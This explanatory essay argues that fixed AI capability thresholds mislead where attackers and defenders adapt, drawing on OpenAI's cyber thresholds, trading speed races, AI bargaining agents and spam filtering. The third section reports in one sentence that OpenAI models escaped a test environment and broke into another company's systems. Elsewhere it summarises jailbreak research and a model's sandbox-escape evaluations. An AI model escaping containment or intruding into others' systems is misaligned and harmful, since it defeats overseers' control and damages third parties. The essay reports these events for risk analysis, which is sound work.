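# Why fixed capability thresholds mislead in domains where AI systems compete against each other

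## What a fixed threshold measures and when the opponent matters

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which promise stronger protections once a model can do certain dangerous things. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, each of which describes something a model can do and the steps the company must take when a model can do it. Thresholds cover dangers as different as help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks. In cyberattacks, as in spam, fraud and trading, somebody is working against the AI system, often with an AI system of their own. The harm a given level of capability does in these activities depends a good deal on the strength of the other side, which changes from year to year and differs from one target to the next.

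OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit unknown software flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. OpenAI must have security controls and safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model at the High level. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

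OpenAI had to apply this rule in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and continued the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training. The company attributed that pause partly to Astra and partly to an incident in which other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute needed for the model runs it covered.

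By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. Two days later the company released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections it had added, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. Because a threshold like this has real consequences, it matters whether it is set at the right level.

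The Critical threshold refers to defenders only through the word "hardened", and gives no date for it. The framework's High threshold for biological weapons, by contrast, compares the model with the tools available in 2021. A browser that counts as hardened in 2026 may no longer qualify by 2029. The wording lets assessors either raise their standard as browsers improve or keep testing against the sort of browser they started with. OpenAI did build a second benchmark from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, but it did so because Astra might have seen the older flaws in training, not because defenders had improved.

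A fixed threshold is a level of capability, defined without reference to any opponent, at which a rule requires action. OpenAI's Critical level nearly fits this definition. A rule that required action at 90% on ExploitBench would fit it fully, because ExploitBench is a static test. Its tasks and defenses do not change in response to the system being tested, and later changes to browsers do not affect a system's score.

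An adversarial domain is an activity in which one party's success depends on defeating another party that can adapt. Getting fraudulent payments past a bank is adversarial because the bank changes its checks when it loses money, but proving theorems is not, since a theorem does not get harder when provers improve. In an adversarial domain, one can replace a fixed threshold with an opponent-indexed measure, which is a system's performance against a named opponent or set of opponents as they are at a stated date. For example, a system might get 3% of fake payments past a particular bank's filter as of March 2026 (the number is invented).

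### A model in which only the gap counts

Suppose attackers and defenders have strengths on one common scale, a for the attacker and d for the defender, and that

P(attacker wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400)).

The formula comes from chess, where it converts two players' ratings into an expected score. The result depends only on the difference between a and d, the capability gap. Two equal sides each win half the time, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

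If a fixed threshold is set at an Elo rating of 2000, an attacker exactly at the threshold wins 24% of the time against a defender rated 2200, since 1/(1 + 10^(200/400)) is about 0.24. The same attacker wins 76% of the time against a defender rated 1800.

| Attacker's chance of winning | Defender at 1800 | Defender at 2000 | Defender at 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker at 1800 | 50% | 24% | 9% |
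| Attacker at 2000 | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| Attacker at 2200 | 91% | 76% | 50% |

A fixed threshold treats every cell in a row alike, but the risk depends only on the gap between the two sides' scores. Adding 200 points to both scores leaves the risk unchanged, so it is constant along each diagonal.

Suppose society can tolerate attackers winning at most a share p of their attempts. The rule should then require action once a reaches d + g, where g = 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)). For p = 50%, g is zero, so the threshold should equal the defender's strength. The fixed rule requires action at 2000 whatever the defender's strength. Against a defender at 2200, it raises a false alarm for every model between 2000 and 2200, since those models would lose more often than they won. If the defender is at 1800, the rule misses every model between 1800 and 2000, even though each would win at least half the time.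 A model at 1900, for instance, would win 64% of its attempts without triggering safeguards. The fixed rule is right for every model only if d equals 2000 − g, and the range of models it gets wrong widens as d moves further from that value.

Whether a fixed threshold is too strict or too lax depends on p, the attacker success rate we are willing to accept. The operator of a power grid might tolerate at most 10%. Then g is about −382, the right threshold against a defender rated 2200 falls to 1818, and the fixed threshold that earlier looked too strict is too lax. So a strong defender is not enough to show that a threshold is overcautious.

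Both errors can occur at the same time. If a bank's defenses are rated 2200 and a small clinic's are rated 1800, a model rated 2000 is a modest threat to the bank and a serious one to the clinic. Its average success rate against the two is 50%, which overstates the threat to the bank and understates the threat to the clinic.

There are still decent reasons to leave d out of a rule. A developer can test its own model before release, but there are millions of defenders, and most of them have never measured their own strength. However, a fixed threshold covers only a system's raw capability. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists this as one of six elements that determine whether an AI system helps attackers or defenders more. The other five are who has access to the system, how easily people can adapt it, how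 it spreads, what safeguards surround it, and the social and technical setting.

### How far the model holds

Some evidence suggests that real contests between AI systems behave roughly like this. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied more than 600 pairings of attacking and target language models. They found that success at "jailbreaking", or getting a model to break its safety rules, followed an S-shaped curve based on the capability gap between attacker and target, not the attacker's absolute strength.

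The weakest assumption is that attackers and defenders can be measured on a common scale. They usually do different jobs, so a test of one doesn't measure the other. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) pairs attack and repair tasks built around the same software flaw, but the two tasks have different success criteria, so a difference in scores is not a calibrated measure of either side's advantage. The definition of a successful defense can also change which side seems to be ahead, because a defender that doesn't have to keep a server running can protect it by shutting it down. In contests between AI attackers and AI defenders, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found that defenders had a significant lead, but it disappeared when they also had to keep their services running.

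A second simplification is to change only one of the two numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as an attacker's chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, and it predicts more successful attacks as AI improves if defenses do not. In the gap model, an attacker who rises from 1800 to 2000 against a defender who stays at 2000 goes from a 24% chance of success to 50%, an uplift of about 2.1. If the defender also gains 200 points, the attacker's chance stays at 24% and the uplift is 1.

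The formula also describes a single attempt, and attackers usually make more than one. Ten independent attempts at 24% each give a 94% chance of at least one success. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works this out for a target with n layers of defense, each of which fails with probability p. An attack succeeds only if all the layers fail, so the chance of at least one breach in N independent attacks is 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. In a variant where the layers only slow the attacker until someone notices, each attack's chance of success depends on the speed of detection relative to the speed of attack. If AI speeds up both sides by the same factor, that chance stays the same. But faster attackers can launch more attacks each month, so the chance of at least one breach rises even though the gap between the two sides is unchanged.

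Lohn's results are nonetheless fairly reassuring for defenders. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk from five attacks at about 0.1%. By the same formula, another 17 such layers would keep it there against five million attacks. This assumes that the layers fail independently, which is a demanding assumption because software often shares components. The risk of a breach is also more sensitive to the relative speed of the two sides than to a speedup they share, though both matter. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn concludes that when attacks and defenses both become more numerous, defenders have to succeed more often to keep intrusions constant. If attempts go from 100 a year to 1,000, the attackers' success rate must fall from 2% to 0.2% to keep intrusions at two a year.

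### Harm from the gap, from the level and from the race

The harm from theft and network break-ins depends mostly on the gap between attackers' and defenders' capabilities. It grows when attackers pull ahead and shrinks when defenders do, so the absolute capability of either side is a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

Other harm depends only on the attacker's level, either because the victim cannot adapt or because adapting barely helps. If a router's maker no longer issues fixes, its d never changes, so the gap rises with the attacker's level and a fixed threshold works as it should. How much adapting helps depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy attack is relative to defense given what each side can spend, which varies a great deal between fields. The formula can include this balance as a bonus b for the attacker, with a + b in place of a. If b is 400, a defender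 who is as capable as the attacker still loses 91% of the time. Biology may be such a field, because a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one.

The cost of the race depends on how much each side spends to keep up with the other, which can't be read off a, d or the difference between them. Imagine that a bank and the fraudsters who attack it both gain 400 points over five years. The fraudsters succeed as often as before, so a measure of the gap would show no change. Yet both sides have spent money to gain those points, and the bank's customers may now need three steps to log in. Lohn mentions that additional defenses can slow systems down, annoy users and add expense.

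### Why everyone may cross the line while the gap remains

The cost of reaching a given capability level also falls over time, which complicates the use of a fixed threshold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple account of who reaches a given level and when.

A developer spends money on computing power to train a model. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, and algorithms convert the operations into a model with a certain performance. Performance can be written as f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the investment, f_h the price performance of the hardware and f_a the efficiency of the algorithms. Both conversions improve over time. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the computation needed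 for a standard image-recognition result every nine months. Training a model to 93% accuracy on that task cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

This improvement has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less investment, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, for the richest developer as much as for anyone. On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve shifts, which can be read as a move to the left (the access effect) or upward (the performance effect).

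Pilz and colleagues then follow three actors, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, as they progress toward a "Capability X" that appears at a fixed level of performance. At first none of them has it. The large investor gains it after one round of improvement, the company after the second, and the individual after the third. By then the other two are well beyond X, and the three actors rank in the same order as at the start.

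Ratings can illustrate what this means for a threshold, although the paper's model doesn't include them and the numbers here are made up. Suppose the large investor starts at 1900, the company at 1700 and the individual at 1500, and each gains 100 points a year. They reach a threshold of 2000 after one, three and five years, respectively. Against a target protected by the large investor's latest model, the individual is always 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time, so crossing the threshold in the fifth year doesn't change the individual's chances. Against a target that still has its defenses from the start, rated 1900, the individual's chances rise from 9% to 64% over the five years.

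The leaders' advantage therefore protects defenders only if defenders install what the leaders build. Pilz and colleagues argue that large investors could use their lead to find vulnerabilities before weaker models exploit them. They also argue that these companies may not build defensive tools unprompted, and that automated defenses may need legal permission to act inside sensitive networks.

In this model, the first crossing of a fixed threshold shows that a capability exists and that others will have it before long. How well society copes depends on how it uses the interval before they do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present interval in cybersecurity a "defender's window", a brief and possibly temporary advantage for those who fix flaws before the ability to exploit them becomes widespread. A fixed threshold can mark the start of such a window, but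 it is much less useful for telling when the window closes, or for whom.

When performance has a ceiling, others can catch up with the leaders. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little to gain. Near such a limit, the performance effect fades for leaders while the access effect continues for everyone else. If the ratings above stopped at 2400, the large investor would get there in year five and the individual in year nine. From year nine on, each attack by the individual would be an even match. Pilz and colleagues expect the offense-defense balance to become especially important at this point, because superior models no longer compensate for a field that favors the attacker. Leaders would keep one advantage, since they can afford to run many more copies.

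This argument assumes that investment stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and that people use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. The first two probably understate the gap. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, an increase no individual could match. Leading developers have also become reluctant to publish their methods. The third assumption can overstate the gap, because someone who steals a model, or downloads one whose developer has released its parameters, doesn't have to train it. In the example, the individual would go from 1500 to nearly 1900 in an afternoon, almost closing a gap that had stayed the same through years of steady progress.

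In some domains, even a small gap may bring large rewards. Pilz and colleagues use "zero-sum competition" for settings where value comes only from outperforming an opponent, such as trading, law and competition for audiences, though they add that the market as a whole can still grow. They suggest that leaders may continue to dominate such domains with only a marginal performance advantage. The gap formula doesn't quite support this, since a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of contests. For a small lead to bring large rewards, the winner has to take the whole prize each time, or the contest has to repeat very often. Over 10,000 rounds, a 10-point lead produces about 290 more wins than losses. Algorithmic trading can meet both conditions, since a slightly faster trader can take a small opportunity before anyone else does, and such opportunities recur often.

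## Trading: speed races and bargaining agents

Many of the small opportunities that fast traders compete for exist because nearly the same thing trades in two places. A futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trades in Chicago, and a fund that holds the shares in the index trades in New York. Over a minute or an hour, the two prices move together, as they should. But when the price in Chicago jumps, offers already posted in New York stay at the old price until someone withdraws them or trades on them. For a moment, anyone who has seen the new price can still trade at the old one. Doing so is called latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay between an event and a system's response to it.

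Suppose a firm has offered to sell shares in a fund at $100.00, and a jump in futures prices in Chicago makes them worth $100.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy. If the cancellation arrives first, the firm avoids losing five cents a share. If it arrives late, the fastest buyer gains that amount. A trading program can win this race on speed alone, without a forecast, inside information or a clever strategy. This makes the race useful for comparing capability with harm, because every firm's speed can be measured on the same scale, which is rarely true of the capabilities of attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

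Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, followed the Chicago contract and the New York fund from 2005 to 2011. Competition shortened the median arbitrage opportunity from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit on each unit traded stayed near 0.08 index points.

A system that took 50 milliseconds to respond would have been fast enough for most of these opportunities in 2005 but too slow for most of them in 2011. A regulator therefore could not have chosen a good fixed threshold for "dangerously fast" trading systems. A limit of 10 milliseconds, which might have suited 2011, would have missed systems that won comfortably in 2005 by responding in 50. A limit of 50 would have caught those systems, but by 2011 it would also have covered many that were too slow to win much. The winners' profit per trade was about the same in both years, so no fixed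 limit in milliseconds would have tracked profit.

### Why the prize does not depend on speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim explain this with a model in which N trading firms see public news at the same instant and react equally fast. One firm posts prices to buy from investors slightly below the asset's value and sell to them slightly above it, and earns that margin, h, on every investor's trade. The other N − 1 firms wait for the posted prices to go stale. When news moves the value by more than h, the quoting firm sends a cancellation and each of the others sends an order to trade at the old price.

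The exchange processes these messages one at a time. Since all N firms are equally fast, each message has the same chance of coming first. The quoting firm therefore escapes with probability 1/N and takes the loss with probability (N − 1)/N. Its chance of taking the loss rises from 50% with two firms to 90% with ten, because it must beat every rival to escape.

Let V be the number of investor trades in a day, and let L be what the quoting firm would lose in a day if it never managed to cancel in time. Then:

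- the quoting firm earns V × h − L × (N − 1)/N
- each waiting firm earns L/N

Any firm can choose either role, so in equilibrium both must be equally profitable. Setting the two profits equal gives V × h = L. N cancels out, and reaction times never appear. The quoting firm sets its margin wide enough for investors to cover the cost of stale prices. That cost depends on how often and how far prices jump.

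For example, if L is $1,000 a day and there are five firms, the quoting firm collects $1,000 from investors and loses $800 to its rivals, which leaves it $200. Each of the four rivals also makes $200. With ten firms, each would make $100, and investors would still pay $1,000.

The model also accounts for the arms race. If the equipment needed to keep up costs each firm $100 a day, firms keep entering until there are ten, and together they spend the whole $1,000 on speed. If a new cable then made all ten faster at the same cost, investors would still pay the same amount. Firms have spent heavily on such improvements. In 2010, Spread Networks completed a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

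A firm that falls behind suffers because it stops winning races. The capability gap between two firms is therefore a good guide to which of them will collect the money, but not to how much investors pay in total. This cost to investors is harm from the race, one of the three kinds of harm set out earlier.

Budish, Cramton and Shim's remedy is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval τ, say 100 milliseconds, and then matches them all at once at a single price. If news arrives early in the interval, every firm has time to react. A slower firm is exposed only if news arrives so late that a faster rival can still respond but the slower firm can't. If the faster firm's advantage is δ, that window lasts δ, so the advantage matters for only a share δ/τ of the news. With an advantage of 0.1 milliseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds, the share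 is one in a thousand.

Even in that last stretch the fast firms would gain little, because several of them would want to buy the same underpriced shares. In an auction the highest bidder gets them, so the firms would bid the price up toward the shares' new value. Investors may have to wait a fraction of a second for their trades, but trading programs can carry on with everything else they do.

The interval τ is also a fixed number of milliseconds, but it only has to be large compared with the advantage δ. As firms get faster and the differences between them shrink, a 100-millisecond auction therefore gives more protection, while a 50-millisecond speed limit becomes meaningless.

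### What the races cost in London

For years researchers couldn't count these races, because ordinary market data records trades and changes to posted prices but not failed attempts, so a race looked like a normal trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) solved this problem in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* by using the full record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's financial regulator had obtained using its legal powers. The record covers 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contains about 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest British stocks, including every order that arrived too late and every failed cancellation.

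They counted a race when at least two participants sent messages to trade or cancel orders in the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. At least one of them had to be trying to trade rather than cancel an order. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. This window was usually about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500.

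By this definition, the average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two relevant ones would have fallen within 500 microseconds of each other only about four times a day, so few of these races can be coincidences. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, but the median was 46 microseconds because some races were much less close. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the edge of the exchange's network first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

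In an average FTSE 100 stock, races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Six firms had 82% of the race wins and 87% of the race losses. The model predicts roughly this pattern, in which firms of nearly equal speed win some races and lose others while everyone else hardly competes.

Quoting firms in London escaped less often than the simplest version of the model predicts. Races had 3.3 participants on average, so a quoting firm as fast as the rest should have cancelled in time in about 30% of races, but cancellations won only about 10%. The likely reason is that many of those who post prices don't take part in the races. Traders outside the top six supplied 58% of the volume that others took in races. Aquilina and colleagues show that a slow quoting firm fits into the same model. It loses every race, but the margin that makes fast firms indifferent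 between quoting and waiting is just wide enough for it to break even.

The average race was worth only about £2, and in around a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later. The winners' total profits came to about 0.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading outside races, so an investor who trades £10,000 of shares pays about 50 pence. That is still a sizable part of the cost of trading, since the average spread in the data was just over 3 basis points. The study estimates that a market design without latency arbitrage would make trading about 17% cheaper on this measure. It also estimates that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how long a window counts as a race.

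The global figure is the least certain of these numbers because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange. The London figures are much firmer, and they fit the idea that speed doesn't determine the total profit available from races. Daily race profits rose and fell closely with trading volume, and their ratio to volume stayed roughly constant. By 2015 the races had moved from milliseconds to microseconds, and they were still profitable.

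### The industry's objection, and what exchanges did

The industry disputes that any of this matters much. Bill Harts, who headed a lobby group for high-frequency traders, said in 2016 that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth". The industry's best evidence is that trading is much cheaper than when people on trading floors handled most of it. Aquilina and colleagues accept that costs have fallen, and say ordinary households needn't worry about latency arbitrage when they plan their retirement savings.

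However, most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people. The later push from milliseconds to microseconds came with much smaller savings. Comparing today's markets with the old trading floors also doesn't settle whether the speed race is worthwhile. The comparison is a good argument against returning to human traders but a much weaker one against batch auctions, which would be just as electronic.

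Between 2015 and 2019, five exchanges proposed "speed bumps", short delays meant to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. The American exchange IEX won approval in 2016 for a 350-microsecond delay, which gives it time to update certain orders before anyone can trade on their old prices. In 2020, the US securities regulator rejected a proposal from another American exchange, Cboe EDGA, to delay incoming trades but not cancellations.

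Batch auctions have made less progress. Cboe's European exchange runs auctions that last up to a tenth of a second, but alongside continuous trading. Taiwan's stock exchange replaced batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020. Aquilina and colleagues noted in 2021 that regulators had not reached a broad consensus on what to do, and that the firms that profit from the race have good reason to defend the present rules.

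### Stronger and weaker bargaining agents

The fastest trader gets an obvious bargain. Skill matters when the price is negotiable, and people have begun to use AI agents to negotiate for them. If both sides do so, the agents' relative skill could affect the price.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over real products, from electronics to cars and houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. They had up to 30 rounds to agree, and any change in price helped one side as much as it hurt the other.

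To estimate the cost of a weak agent, the study used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models as the weak ones, and compared the 39 deals that every pairing completed. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as the buyer, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less than it did as the seller.

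These percentages probably understate what a weak agent costs a seller, because they measure the sale price rather than the profit. If a product costs the seller $80 and its price falls from $100 to $86, the price drops 14% but the profit drops 70%. But the average payment in these deals was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates the result, and someone buying a phone might not lose the same share.

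Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings instead of simulated products. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then haggled for them over the office's messaging system for a week, and people could not intervene. The company ran this market four times. In two runs, everyone was represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants exchanged goods only for one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals.

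For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Random assignment makes the comparison unusually good, but the agents chose which deals to pursue, so Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained harder. Anthropic also sells both models, and the result favors the more expensive one.

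In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) returned to simulation to control the terms more tightly. They studied contracts between companies and their suppliers, some of which AI agents already negotiate, including for Walmart. In their experiment, a seller and a buyer had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. They report how much of the profit from the deal each side kept.

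In 480 of its negotiations, GPT-5.2 faced the smaller GPT-5-mini from the same company. The table shows the results alongside those of the other two experiments.

| Stronger and weaker model | Cost of using the weaker model as buyer | Cost of using the weaker model as seller |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1; GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models | Pays 1–2% more | Receives 7–14% less |
| Claude Opus 4.5; Claude Haiku 4.5 | Pays $2.45 more per item | Receives $2.68 less per item |
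| GPT-5.2; GPT-5-mini | Gets 35% of the profit instead of 38% | Gets 48% of the profit instead of 62% |

The stronger model did better in every case, whether buying or selling, but in both simulations a weak seller cost its owner far more than a weak buyer did. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern among their other models. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. The office market had no such imbalance, so the imbalance may come from how the simulations set up the two roles.

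Users of the weaker model got worse prices even in the office market, where dozens of agents were looking for deals. In the paired simulations, a weak agent had nobody else to deal with. The office market was small and friendly, however. Researchers can test whether competition protects weaker agents under other conditions with *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market in which AI agents search for businesses, make inquiries and pay.

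### How to tell which agent is stronger

So far "stronger" has meant a newer or larger model, which seems to work within one company's range but works less well across companies. Liang and Xu also paired the top models of three companies with each other, in 1,440 negotiations. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 67% of the profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. Yet when each bargained with a copy of itself, both models captured nearly all the profit the deal could yield. The two were about equally good at finding a valuable contract, but Gemini-3-Pro was much better at getting its share of the profit.

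The study shows that a general ranking of models is a poor guide to who will win a negotiation. Its conclusion that a model's maker can matter more than its capability goes a little further than the evidence, since it didn't pair one company's best model with another company's weaker one. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that general benchmark scores can be a poor guide to negotiating ability, in a test where six models haggled over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have close scores on static general benchmarks, but GPT-4.1 mini negotiated much worse. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller and a weak buyer.

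These results fit poorly with the simple gap model, which gives each system a single rating. Under that model, a system bargaining with its own copy should split the profit evenly. But the buyer took 91% of the profit when Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, and 38% when GPT-5.2 did. A bargaining agent needs at least separate ratings as a buyer and as a seller, and even those may not hold across opponents.

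Instructions can also matter, though the evidence is mixed. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly the deal would lose value for each side as talks continued. In pairings of the top models, buyers got 81% of the profit when the deal lost value slowly for them and quickly for the seller, and 46% when the positions were reversed. But in Anthropic's office market, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no clear benefit. This may be because Liang and Xu's instructions changed what each side stood to lose, while requests to be aggressive mostly changed the agents' tone.

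Some failures depend much less on the opponent. Liang and Xu told every agent to refuse contracts that would lose it money. When copies of the same model negotiated, one side accepted such a contract 36% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and never with any of the three top models. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, buyers running on the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested exceeded their budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. A fixed minimum standard makes sense for these failures. A company can require an agent to pass a test of the arithmetic involved before it negotiates, or have a simple program check each contract before the agent signs. Either would stop the agent from accepting a plainly bad contract, but wouldn't get it a better price from a stronger opponent.

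### Whether the losing side noticed

*Project Deal* was the only one of these experiments with people on the losing side who could have noticed their disadvantage. After the bargaining, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs without saying which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be chance.

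Participants also ranked the four runs by what they ended up with. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 preferred their Haiku run. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study could have missed a moderate preference. Most people showed no clear sign of noticing the difference, but some may have noticed it.

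They might have missed it because someone who sells a bike for $38 sees a completed sale at a plausible price. The survey let participants compare the runs, but in an ordinary market they would see only one outcome and would mistake the price their weak agent got for the going rate. Investors in London were in a similar position, because a race added pennies to the cost of a trade and only the exchange kept the failed messages that showed a race had happened.

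### What would change if everyone had the same system

The losses in the two kinds of trading have different causes. In Budish, Cramton and Shim's model of the speed race, giving everyone equally good systems would not help investors, because the model already assumes equal speeds. Investors lose because of the market's rules, under which the exchange still processes one message before the others and someone collects the prize. A faster connection might help a pension fund avoid some losses, but it would add another competitor to the race without reducing the prize.

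In bargaining, the loss comes mainly from the gap in capability between the agents. The losses people took in the office market from having Haiku did not arise in the two runs where everyone used Opus. Some unfairness would remain wherever a model is better in one role than in the other, as Qwen3-Max's sellers were at a disadvantage even against buyers using the same model. Giving the party with the weaker agent a better one would still help a good deal, but processing its offers in batches would not help.

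The two cases therefore need different measurements. For speed races, the useful figure is how much investors lose per pound traded, and ranking firms by speed shows only who receives that money. For bargaining, it is the price an agent gets against the agents the other side is currently using, measured separately for buying and selling. That figure goes out of date quickly. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model in an experiment published in June 2025. A shopper who still relied on it at the end of 2026 would probably be the weaker party when negotiating with a seller using a current model, even though DeepSeek-R1's capabilities would not have changed.

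## Spam: senders against filters

Email filters go out of date in the same way. A filter that stops nearly all of this year's spam, or unsolicited bulk email, may let plenty through two years later, because spammers learn what it blocks and change what they send. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) describes the history of spam as a cat-and-mouse game between spammers and email providers.

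The first filters looked for suspicious words. Blocking "Viagra" worked until spammers wrote "V1agra". Some spammers still use such tricks. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful links. The detector corrects spelling and splits run-together words before it classifies a message.

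Providers next added a "report spam" button, which gave filters a steady supply of fresh examples, so they could learn a new wording soon after the first recipients complained. Spammers responded by opening their own accounts, sending their spam there too, and marking it as not spam.

Blacklists record the internet addresses of machines that have sent spam, so that a mail server can refuse messages from those machines without reading them. Spammers therefore needed machines with clean records. They got them by infecting other people's computers and sending spam through these networks, known as botnets, but the clean records didn't last long. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) followed about 40,000 infected machines in the Storm botnet and found 81% of them on one widely used blacklist. Machines added to the list during the study were typically added within an hour and a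 half of receiving their instructions. Receiving servers accepted only about a quarter of Storm's messages, though dead addresses explain some of the failures.

No provider could blacklist Yahoo or Gmail, so spammers also opened free accounts there in bulk. The free services then made new customers pass a CAPTCHA, a test of reading distorted letters, which programs of the time did poorly. Spammers got around this by paying for people in low-wage countries to do the reading. Competition among the services selling this labor cut the price of solving a thousand CAPTCHAs from about $10 in 2007 to about $1 by 2010. A fixed threshold might be based on whether a program can read distorted letters, but that capability hardly mattered once spammers could hire people to do it at that price.

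### What a million messages earn

A spammer's profit on a million messages is

profit = 1,000,000 × f × r × m − c

where f is the share of messages that reach an inbox, r the share of those that lead to a sale, m the spammer's margin on a sale and c the cost of sending a million messages. The filter mostly determines f. Better writing can raise r, and perhaps f as well if the filter reads the text.

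Kanich and colleagues measured most of this from inside the Storm botnet. They ran eight machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators to infected computers, and changed the links in some of the spam to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. Over 26 days, almost 350 million messages brought 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, which they counted as sales. These purchases totaled $2,732, or $7.86 per million messages. At a 50% commission, typical at the time, the sender would have earned $3.93 per million.

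Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 to send a million messages. Anyone who paid that price would have lost about $76 on each million, yet Storm kept sending. Kanich and colleagues suggest that Storm's operators were advertising their own pharmacy and sending the messages for much less than spammers for hire charged.

In the same study, the share of pharmacy spam that reached the inboxes of test accounts depended heavily on the filter, ranging from zero to 0.131% across four filters. The table applies the formula to each share. For illustration, it assumes that the campaign as a whole got 0.131% of its messages into inboxes, which implies about one sale for every 16,000 messages that reached an inbox, and that sending a million messages cost Storm $1.

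| Filter | Messages in the inbox, per million sent | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda appliance | 1,310 | $3.93 | $2.93 |
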